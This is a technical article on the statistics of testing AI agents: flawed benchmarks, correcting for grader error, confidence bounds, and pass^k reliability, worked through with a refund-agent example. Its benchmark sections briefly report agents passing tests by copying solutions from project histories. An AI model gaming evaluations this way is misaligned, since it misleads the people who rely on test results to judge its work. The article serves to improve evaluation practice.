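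Reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of all the problems, was a test that required implementation details that the problem didn't specify. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used another name would fail.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed. This selection also made the audit good at finding correct work that the tests rejected, but poor at finding incorrect work that they accepted.

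OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem did not mention. A pass on such a task is weak evidence that the model can fix an unfamiliar problem.

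OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Both figures could be too low, since neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The engineers named tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

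Agents can pass even sound tests by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

METR (2026) looked for bad work that passes the tests, the opposite of the error that OpenAI's first audit examined. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejections concerned only code quality, so how many count as failures depends on whether the task requires code that works or code that a project would accept. The agents also could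 not revise their work after feedback, which human developers normally can.

METR found little sign that tests were too strict. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one of those problems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI deliberately picked the problems where overly strict tests were most likely.

METR tested the maintainers' consistency by giving them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Expert review is imperfect too, and a team that compares tests with a single expert's verdict will blame the tests for some of the expert's errors.

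### Model judges and human reviewers

Model judges can read whole trajectories at low cost, but their accuracy varies widely. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by phone agents and had two to four graduate students label each one. They tested six judging methods, each with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and a simple judge that saw a sample of screenshots matched or beat more elaborate methods in most cases. The students agreed with one another 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences.

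An accuracy of 90.9% would not be enough for the shop, because the judge would grade about 27 of the 300 runs wrongly, more than twice the number of failures the shop is trying to count. The judge's accuracy may also not be the same on the shop's runs. About half of the runs in the study were failures, but the refund agent rarely fails, so the judge's accuracy at the shop would depend almost entirely on how it grades successful runs. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that one model tended to mark successful runs as failures, while another tended to mark failed runs as successes, so two judges with the same accuracy can give very different failure rates.

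A judge's errors in opposite directions sometimes cancel out. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a model judge with human graders on 128 runs by an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6. The judge and the graders disagreed about 148 individual requirements. The judge was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so its average score was close to the human one. But this balance depends on how often the agent fails. If the agent failed less often, the same judge would have fewer failures to overlook and more successes to mark down.

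High agreement can also be misleading when one answer is much more common. Two reviewers who each failed 4% of the shop's runs at random would agree on 92% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labeled the errors in agents' trajectories and agreed 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.47. A model's labels matched the human ones about as well (kappa 0.54). These labels described types of error, which are harder to agree on than whether a refund reached the right account.

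### Correcting the failure rate for grader error

The shop can correct its failure rate if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of error. Let f be the true failure rate, d the share of true failures that the grader catches, and e the share of successes that it wrongly fails. The failures it marks are a mixture of real ones and false ones:

observed failure rate = d f + e (1 − f).

Solving for f gives

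f = (observed failure rate − e) / (d − e).

If d is 0.6 and e is 0.01, an observed failure rate of 4% implies a true failure rate of 0.03/0.59, or about 5.1%. In the shop's 300 runs, that means about 15 refunds were wrong. The grader caught nine of them and missed six. It also wrongly failed three good runs, bringing the total it marked as failures to 12.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, where f is the share of people who have a disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and show that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. With the shop's values, the two kinds of error cancel at a true failure rate of about 2.4%. The observed rate is too low for agents that fail more often than that and too high for agents that fail less often, so good and bad agents look more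 alike than they are.

METR adjusted for its maintainers' errors by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68%. This is a special case of the formula, in which maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the true success rate is lower than METR's adjusted figure.

When failures are rare, small changes in e have a large effect on the corrected failure rate. If d stays at 0.6, the corrected rate is 6.7% when e is zero, 3.4% when e is 0.02, and zero when e is 0.04. When e is above 0.04, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which means that the estimates are inconsistent with each other.

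### Why more runs do not help

Suppose the true failure rate is 5.1% and the shop tests 30,000 requests instead of 300, with the same grader. It will observe about 1,200 failures, and its 95% interval will be about 3.8% to 4.2%, well below the true rate. With 300 runs, the interval extended up to 6.5% and included the true rate, but only because the small sample made it wide. More runs narrow the interval without reducing the grader's bias.

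*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves the same point by splitting a judge's expected squared error into variance and squared bias. Asking the judge to grade the same run many times averages out its random variation but leaves its bias, such as a tendency to overrate long answers. To measure that bias, the shop needs some runs whose true outcomes it knows.

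### Estimating the grader's error rates

The shop could have people carefully review runs from earlier tests until they have 50 true failures and 200 true successes. If the grader caught 30 of the failures and wrongly failed 2 of the successes, the estimates are d = 30/50 = 0.6 and e = 2/200 = 0.01.

The 50 failures must not come only from runs that the grader had already failed, because the grader would then appear to catch everything. Relying on customer complaints would miss some failures, since few people complain about a refund that is too large. A random sample avoids both problems but takes more work, because reviewers would have to read about 1,000 runs to find 50 failures at a failure rate of 5%.

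Uncertainty about d and e makes the bound on f wider. If n is the number of test runs, p the observed failure rate, and m₁ and m₂ the numbers of reviewed failures and successes, the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues give is, in the letters used here,

[p(1 − p)/n + f² d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − f)² e(1 − e)/m₂] / (d − e)².

For the shop, 69% of the variance comes from the 300 test runs, 7% from estimating d and 24% from estimating e. Estimating e adds more uncertainty than estimating d, even with four times as many reviews, because e applies to the 95% of runs that succeed. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating both rates in a small pilot before dividing the remaining reviews. For the shop, the best division is about four reviews of successes for every review of a failure.

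Their interval, which also adjusts for small counts, gives the shop an upper bound of about 9.3% at 95% confidence. This bound is approximate and relies on only two wrongly failed runs. A cruder bound needs no approximation. Since d f is part of the observed failure rate, f cannot exceed the observed rate divided by d. At 97.5% confidence each, the exact binomial upper limit for the observed rate is 6.9% and the lower limit for d is 45%, which together bound f at about 15% with 95% confidence. The shop's original 6.5% is still a valid bound on the rate of failing the check, but a claim about wrong refunds has to use one of these larger figures.

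Resampling is another way to include all the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers redrew the papers and both error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results.

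None of these methods can make a correction reliable if it rests on only a handful of labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the error rates for a film catalog from only three examples, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero. A poor grader can also make the correction unreliable, even with plenty of labels, because the formula divides by d − e. If d is 0.15 and e is 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one.

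The judge's error rates must also apply to the agent under test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of successes and failures changes, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether the work is correct. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this condition can fail badly. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, d − e was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In these data, correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could make the better model appear worse with high statistical confidence.

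The shop would face this problem after an update. Suppose the old agent failed mostly by paying wrong amounts, which a check of accounts catches, and the new one fails mostly by skipping identity checks, which a check of accounts misses. Using the old value of d would then make the new agent look far safer than it is.

### Combining many model grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids carrying error rates over from one agent to another. People review a random sample of the current agent's runs, and a model grades both that sample and many other runs. In the version that Fiedler describes, the estimate is

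human failure rate on the sample + λ × (model's failure rate on the other runs − model's failure rate on the sample).

Suppose the shop collects 10,000 runs and people review a random 300 of them. The reviewers find that 5.0% failed, while the model marks 4.0% of the same 300 as failed. The model marks 4.6% of the other 9,700 as failed, so the sample seems to have contained slightly fewer failures than the rest, and the method raises the reviewers' estimate. With λ = 1, it adds the full difference of 0.6 percentage points, which gives 5.6%.

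The weight λ controls how much the model's grades count and is chosen to reduce the variance. For a model with d = 0.6 and e = 0.01, the best λ here is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 5.4%. If the model's grades are useless, λ should be close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human reviews. A biased model does not bias the result in large samples, because both of the model's failure rates contain the same bias, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

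The model's accuracy limits the savings. With these error rates and a true failure rate of 5%, even an unlimited number of model grades would cut the variance by only about 44%, the same reduction as adding roughly 230 human reviews to the 300.

In Fiedler's simulations, intervals from prediction-powered inference stayed close to their stated 95% coverage across the full range of judge quality, while those from the correction with shared error rates did not. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered inference more efficient for pass-or-fail grades. Lee and colleagues object that the method can be biased when the reviewed runs come from a different population than the rest. This matters for a team that reuses old labels, but the shop can sample at random from its own recent runs, so it should prefer this method.

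Both methods treat the human labels as the truth, so any error that the reviewers share carries over into the result. The study of film and product recommendations acknowledges that showing people the model's verdict on the form they filled in may have biased their labels towards it. The shop should hide the model's grade from its reviewers, have two of them judge each run separately against written requirements, and agree in advance how to settle disagreements.

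## How many test runs a claim needs

Even with correct labels, the size of the shop's sample of requests limits what it can claim. The calculations below assume that the grader makes no errors and that the shop runs the agent once on each of n independently drawn requests. Running the agent repeatedly on the same request is no substitute for testing it on more requests. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, 20 runs on each of 20 tasks give an average success rate with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would incorrectly give a standard error of 2.5 points.

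### When every run succeeds

If the failure rate is f, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose the shop wants to claim that f is at most ε. If f were in fact larger than ε, the chance of n clean runs would be below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The shop can therefore make its claim with confidence 1 − δ once (1 − ε)ⁿ is no larger than δ. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε),

rounded up. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

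The table gives the sample sizes for three claims. The last two columns are based on made-up figures of $0.50 per run and five minutes for a person to check each result.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Cost of the runs | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at most 5% of the time | 59 | $29.50 | 5 hours |
| Fails at most 1% of the time | 299 | $149.50 | 25 hours |
| Fails at most 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | $1,497.50 | 250 hours |

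Checking the accounts at $30 an hour costs five times as much as running the agent. A program that checks them would remove most of that cost.

At 95% confidence, the number of runs needed is roughly 3/ε, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. Claiming a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. To claim a failure rate below 1% with 99% confidence instead of 95%, the shop needs 459 clean runs instead of 299.

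A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the rate the 1% claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 2,800 runs.

### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. If k of n runs fail, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. The shop had 12 failures in 300 runs. If the true failure rate were 5%, it would see 12 or fewer failures about 26% of the time, so a 5% rate is quite possible. At a rate of 8%, the chance is about 0.4%. The chance equals the shop's δ of 5% at a failure rate of about 6.4%, which is the bound in its claim. With no failures, the calculation reduces to the zero-failure rule.

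A team that expects a few failures can allow for them by planning a larger sample. To claim a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, it needs 299 runs if none fail, 473 if one fails, 628 if two fail, or 773 if three fail.

More runs also bring the bound closer to the observed rate, but slowly. If the shop ran 3,000 requests and 120 failed, the observed rate would still be 4% and the bound would fall to about 4.6%. Ten times as many runs would cut the gap from 2.4 percentage points to about 0.6.

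### Why the usual error bars can be too narrow

Many evaluators use a simpler method. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Anthropic recommends that researchers report a standard error based on this theorem. For an observed failure rate p̂ over n runs, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval.

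This formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If no run fails, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. Suppose an agent really fails 1% of the time and the shop tests it on 100 requests. The shop will see no failures 37% of the time, and the interval will then miss the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

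*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on simulated benchmarks with known true success rates. The rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so most of the simulated models failed often. Even then, with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. On a real test of tool use with 20 questions, some of the CLT intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 100%.

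The shop's sample of 300 isn't large enough to avoid the problem. The normal approximation gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 5.9%, while the exact bound is 6.4%. If the true failure rate were 5.9%, the shop would see 12 or fewer failures about 10% of the time, twice the 5% error rate it allowed.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation suits benchmarks with thousands of questions. They still favor other methods, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a given sample is large enough for the approximation's assumptions to hold, and the alternatives are just as easy to use and do no worse on large samples.

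Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval tests each candidate failure rate using the spread that rate would produce, instead of the spread estimated from the sample. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. For 12 failures in 300 runs, their one-sided upper bounds are 6.3% and 6.4%, so the choice between them hardly matters here. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they consider wider than necessary.

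The exact bound's extra width is useful for a guarantee, though, because it keeps the chance of error within 5% at every failure rate, whereas the Wilson bound only comes close to that limit on average. After 59 clean runs, the one-sided Wilson bound is 4.4%, but an agent that fails 4.4% of the time would produce 59 clean runs about 7% of the time. The exact bound is just under 5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes a similar choice between methods for comparing two models on the same pass-or-fail questions. It rejects the method with the narrowest accurate intervals because coverage fell to 80% in the worst case, and recommends one whose coverage never fell below 90%.

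### Stopping when the results look good

These bounds assume that the shop fixes the number of runs before the test. Suppose instead that it plans 299 runs, hoping to claim a failure rate of at most 1%, and one run fails. Since 473 runs with one failure would support the same claim, the shop runs 174 more.

If the true failure rate is just above 1%, the first test wrongly supports the claim 5.0% of the time. The second chance raises this error rate to 7.6%, and being willing to continue to 628 runs after two failures raises it to 9.3%. If a shop recalculated the bound after every run, with no limit on the number of runs, the bound would be certain to fall below the true rate eventually. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration.

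A shop that checks its results twice can allow a 2.5% chance of error at each check, which keeps the total chance within 5%. If it wants to check whenever it likes, it needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds, one after each run, that all hold together with 95% confidence.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against each candidate failure rate f. Start with a stake of $1 and choose some other rate q. After a failure, multiply the stake by q/f, and after a success, multiply it by (1 − q)/(1 − f). If f is the true rate, the expected multiplier is

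f × q/f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)/(1 − f) = 1,

so the bet is fair. A result called Ville's inequality states that a stake in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching $20. The shop can therefore rule out f as soon as the stake reaches $20, however often it looks.

Nobody knows the best q in advance, so the shop can spread the first dollar evenly over all values from 0 to 1. The stake against f then reaches $20 when the probability of exactly k failures in n runs, calculated at rate f, is at most 0.05/(n + 1). For 12 failures in 300 runs, this gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate. That is about three percentage points higher than the bound for a number of runs fixed in advance, but it remains valid whenever the shop stops testing.

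The number of runs needed depends on how the shop bets. If it spreads the dollar evenly, a claim of 1% takes 984 clean runs, because most of the money goes on failure rates far too high for this agent. If it puts half the dollar on q = 0 and spreads the rest, the claim takes only 367 clean runs, but the bound for 12 failures in 300 rises slightly, to 9.8%. The shop has to choose the split before the test.

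*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes, which generalize such stakes, to the evaluation of language models. Its method updates an interval after each round of testing and stops when the interval is five percentage points wide. On every dataset tested, fewer than 5% of the final intervals missed the true value. The experiment checked only this stopping rule, and it does not establish that the intervals were correct at every round or that the numerical approximation preserves the guarantee.

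### Very low failure rates

An aircraft control system may need a failure probability of one in a billion. In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not show that software meets such a requirement. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered this limit for a ten-hour mission, which means about one failure in ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

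The requirement is reasonable. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

Fixing faults as they appear can take far too long to reach a very low failure rate, because the returns diminish. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They explain that frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining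 ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Since a claim covers only one version of the agent, the shop can't add clean runs from before a fix to those from after it.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The refund agent is closer to these systems than to a flight controller, since the shop can run many copies at once. But supporting a claim of one failure in a billion refunds would still take about three billion runs without a failure, which would cost $1.5 billion at $0.50 each.

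In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation on faster computers has made much longer tests feasible, but add that doubts about the test equipment and the method for judging outputs then matter more. If the refund agent's grader missed one failure in every thousand runs, the test could not support a claim that the agent fails only once in a million.

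Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though other writers have often credited it with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget, and a claimed failure rate of 0.1% is well within reach.

### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining test results with other evidence would support stronger claims, though the improvement would often fall far short of what the most demanding applications require. A Bayesian calculation can combine the two by starting with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that reflects what the engineers knew before the test.

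Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, but they may be able to justify a single statement about it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". Conservative Bayesian inference uses the prior least favourable to the claim among all those that fit the statement.

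Suppose the shop can justify that 80% and wants to claim that the agent fails at most 1% of the time. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability on a failure rate of 0.1% and the other 20% on a rate just above 1%. The odds in favour of the claim start at 4 to 1, and each clean run multiplies them by 0.999/0.99. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes 173 clean runs instead of 299.

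The saving depends on the engineers' evidence justifying the 80% prior. If it justified only 50%, 173 clean runs would give 83% confidence, and reaching 95% would take 326 runs, more than the ordinary test without a prior. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong. A prior for the refund agent should therefore rest on something others can check, such as results from an earlier version together with evidence that the change was harmless.

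The same prior doesn't help with a claim of 0.1%. The least favourable distribution now puts 80% of the probability at 0.1% and 20% just above it. A clean record is equally likely at both rates, so the confidence stays at 80% after any number of runs. The shop would need stronger prior evidence, for example 80% confidence that the agent never fails. Then 1,558 clean runs would be enough. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that checks for the absence of bugs are better evidence that a program never fails than that it has any particular failure rate. But this approach seems more promising for a few lines of code than for a language model that reads free text.

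### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling means testing the riskiest cases more often than they occur and then reweighting the results to correct for this. Suppose again that the agent fails on half of the foreign-currency requests, which make up 8% of the total, and on none of the others. A random sample of 300 requests estimates the 4% failure rate with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If the shop instead tests 150 foreign-currency requests and 150 others, it can multiply each group's observed failure rate by its share of all requests, 8% or 92%, and add the results. The standard error falls to 0.33 points, which would take 3,600 requests to achieve with random sampling.

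The shop must know the 8% share and have guessed correctly where the failures are. If the agent also makes a rare mistake on domestic requests, the new design is less likely to find it, because it tests only 150 domestic requests instead of about 276. If none of those failed, the upper bound on the domestic failure rate would be 2.0% instead of 1.1%. No choice of weights can reveal failures on a type of request that the shop never selects.

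Splitting divides a rare event into stages that must happen in order. The tester starts runs from a saved state at each stage and multiplies the stage probabilities. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reanalyses a test by Phuong and colleagues (2024) in which the rare event was an AI agent completing a dangerous task. The task had four milestones, and two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs from the start of each milestone. With 40 failed runs of the whole task, the upper bound on the agent's success rate at 97.5% confidence would be 8.8%. Multiplying across the four stages lowers that bound to about 1 in 16,600 for one uninterrupted attempt, using the same number of failed runs.

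That gain depends on the assumption that each stage's measured probability remains an upper limit whatever happened in earlier stages. Otherwise the product can be too low, as it was for the two steps decided by a single coin toss. The prepared states must also represent those that an agent reaches by itself, which the test does not check. Højmark and colleagues (2024) found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task, which is dangerous here because the estimate is meant to be an upper limit.

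The calculation also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. For the same record, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* certifies at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 milestone attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts.

A third approach extrapolates from the worst cases seen so far. Suppose 90 of 3,000 refunds are wrong by more than $10, and 9 by more than $100. Errors above $100 are a tenth as common as errors above $10, so the shop might estimate that 0.03% of refunds are wrong by more than $1,000, although it has never seen one. This assumes the pattern continues beyond the data. The estimate would be too high if the payment system blocks refunds above $500, and too low if a misplaced decimal point can turn a $40 refund into $4,000.

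## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

To find out whether its agent would handle the same request correctly on every attempt, the shop needs repeated runs. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability ρ, and its runs are independent once the task is fixed, two measures describe k runs at that task:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ.
- pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, ρᵏ.

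Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, became common in 2021 in tests of models that write code, where one working program among several attempts may be enough. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Pass^k measures reliability, which matters in customer service because thousands of customers may make nearly the same request, and each of them gets one attempt.

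Nobody knows ρ, so both measures have to be estimated. If c of n runs succeeded, the unbiased estimators are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The second formula takes every possible group of k runs out of the n and gives the share of groups with no failure. The first gives the share with at least one success. Neither works for k larger than n.

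### Eight successes in ten runs

Suppose the shop runs one request ten times in a test environment and the agent succeeds eight times. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one contains no failures, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Plugging the observed success rate into ρᵏ instead gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

With ten runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 0 for seven or fewer successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. If the true success rate is 80%, this estimate averages 16.8%, which is the true pass^8. The plug-in estimate, which raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, averages 28.7% because the eighth power magnifies overestimates of the success rate more than underestimates. Milletarì and Kundu show that the plug-in estimate of pass^k is too high on average whenever k is above 1 and the true success rate is between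 0 and 100%, exclusive.

For this one request, though, both estimates are very uncertain. With eight successes in ten, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%, so pass^8 could be anywhere from 0.2% to 82%. Being unbiased helps only when averaging over many tasks, because the unbiased estimate's errors then tend to cancel, while the plug-in estimate's errors do not. Li and colleagues still prefer the plug-in estimate for their benchmark, because the unbiased one is zero on every task with fewer than k successes and so barely separates the weaker models. That is a fair reason when ranking models, but a guarantee shouldn't rest on the plug-in estimate, because it is biased upward.

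### The same average can hide very different agents

Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | 80% on every task | Perfect on 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 16.8% | 80% |
| pass@8 | Over 99.99% | 80% |

These two agents are the extremes, because an agent with an average success rate of μ must have a pass^k between μᵏ and μ. The shop's agent succeeded on 96% of requests. If that rate is exact, its pass^8 is between 72% and 96%.

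The shop can learn something about where its agent falls by rerunning only the 12 requests that failed. Let f be the failure rate and r the share of failed requests that fail again. The chance that both of two runs fail is f × r, so

pass^2 = 1 − 2f + f r.

If failures are random, only about 4% of the reruns should fail, and pass^2 is about 92.2%. If the same requests always fail, all 12 fail again and pass^2 is 96%. Nine repeat failures out of 12 would give 95%, and would give the engineers reason to look for something those requests have in common. Estimating pass^k for larger values of k takes more runs, including reruns of requests that succeeded the first time.

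### Dividing a budget between tasks and repeats

Suppose the shop tests M tasks drawn independently from its population and runs each one N times. A task's observed pass rate can differ from the overall average μ for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than average, which contributes the variance of ρ across tasks, written τ². The N runs are also only a sample of what the agent does on that task, which contributes ρ(1 − ρ)/N. Write w for the average of ρ(1 − ρ) over tasks. The two contributions add up, because the sampling error averages zero on every task, and averaging over M independent tasks divides their sum by M:

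variance of the mean pass rate = (τ² + w/N)/M.

More repeats shrink only the second term, so even with unlimited runs the variance stays at τ²/M.

With one run per task, the variance is μ(1 − μ)/M for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, because τ² + w always equals μ(1 − μ). For a fixed total of B runs, the variance is (N τ² + w)/B, which grows with N unless every task is equally hard. The table shows the standard error of the shop's failure rate, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing 300 runs among tasks when the true rate is 4%.

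| Design | Failures strike at random | Variance split equally | The same requests always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 requests, 1 run each | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60 requests, 5 runs each | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 requests, 10 runs each | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Repeats never improve the estimate here, and the shop doesn't know in advance which column applies to it. If it only wants the average failure rate, it should therefore use each run on a new request.

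New tasks can cost more than extra runs, however. If preparing a task costs a and each run costs b, the most precise design for a given budget has about

N = √(a w/(b τ²))

runs per task. Suppose that setting up a realistic request and its expected records costs $10, a run with automatic grading costs $0.50, and the variance is split equally. The formula gives about 4.5 runs. For $1,000, the shop could run 80 requests five times each with a standard error of 1.7 points, or about 95 requests once each with a standard error of 2.0 points.

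The unbiased estimator of pass^k needs at least k runs on a task. One workable compromise is to run all 300 requests once and repeat a random subset. The engineers must compute pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall pass rate to the kth power usually gives a much lower figure.

### Twenty runs at each of 507 tasks

Li and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind in Thinkingbox, a simulated business environment they first published in August 2026. They tested 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for 10,140 runs per model.

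The grader catches many failures by checking records and side effects. In an analysis of 79,853 failed runs, 67% had changed a record and ended cleanly, with no error in the last tool response. A grader that checked only for those signs would have passed them. Most tasks have no requirement for the final message, so a run that makes the right changes but misreports them to the customer can still pass. Crashes and connection errors count as failures.

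The 95% intervals in the table come from repeatedly redrawing the 507 tasks while keeping each task's 20 results together.

| Model | pass@1 (95% interval) | Reported pass^20 (95% interval) | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% (62.8–70.2) | 47.5% (43.2–51.8) | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% (62.2–68.5) | 30.6% (26.7–34.5) | 128 | 45 |
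| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% (58.7–65.2) | 22.0% (18.5–25.5) | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% (55.2–61.7) | 25.4% (21.7–29.1) | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% (54.3–62.3) | 46.9% (42.6–51.2) | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% (54.3–60.4) | 17.6% (14.4–20.8) | 68 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% (28.6–35.6) | 15.5% (12.4–18.7) | 70 | 222 |

Ranking the models by pass^20 instead of pass@1 moves GPT-6 Astra from fifth to second and Claude Opus 4.6 from 13th to seventh. GPT-5.4 falls from second to third, and GPT-5.6 Sol from third to fifth. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by about one point on pass@1, well within the uncertainty, but by 17 points on pass^20.

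The pass^20 column seems to mix estimators. Li and colleagues describe it as the plug-in estimate, but the figure for Claude Opus 5 equals 241/507, which is the unbiased estimate when n and k are both 20. The share of tasks passed every time is a fairer basis for comparison. It is 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 25.2% for GPT-5.4 and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. The order of the top five stays the same, but Claude Opus 4.6 moves narrowly ahead of Kimi-K3 into sixth place.

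GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the two invented agents. Their averages are almost the same, but Astra gave the same result all 20 times on 75% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 20%. Kimi-K3 also had the highest pass@20 of any model, at 93.9%, though that helps a user only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. Raising Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5% to the 20th power would predict a pass^20 of 0.03%, but its actual pass^20 was more than a thousand times higher.

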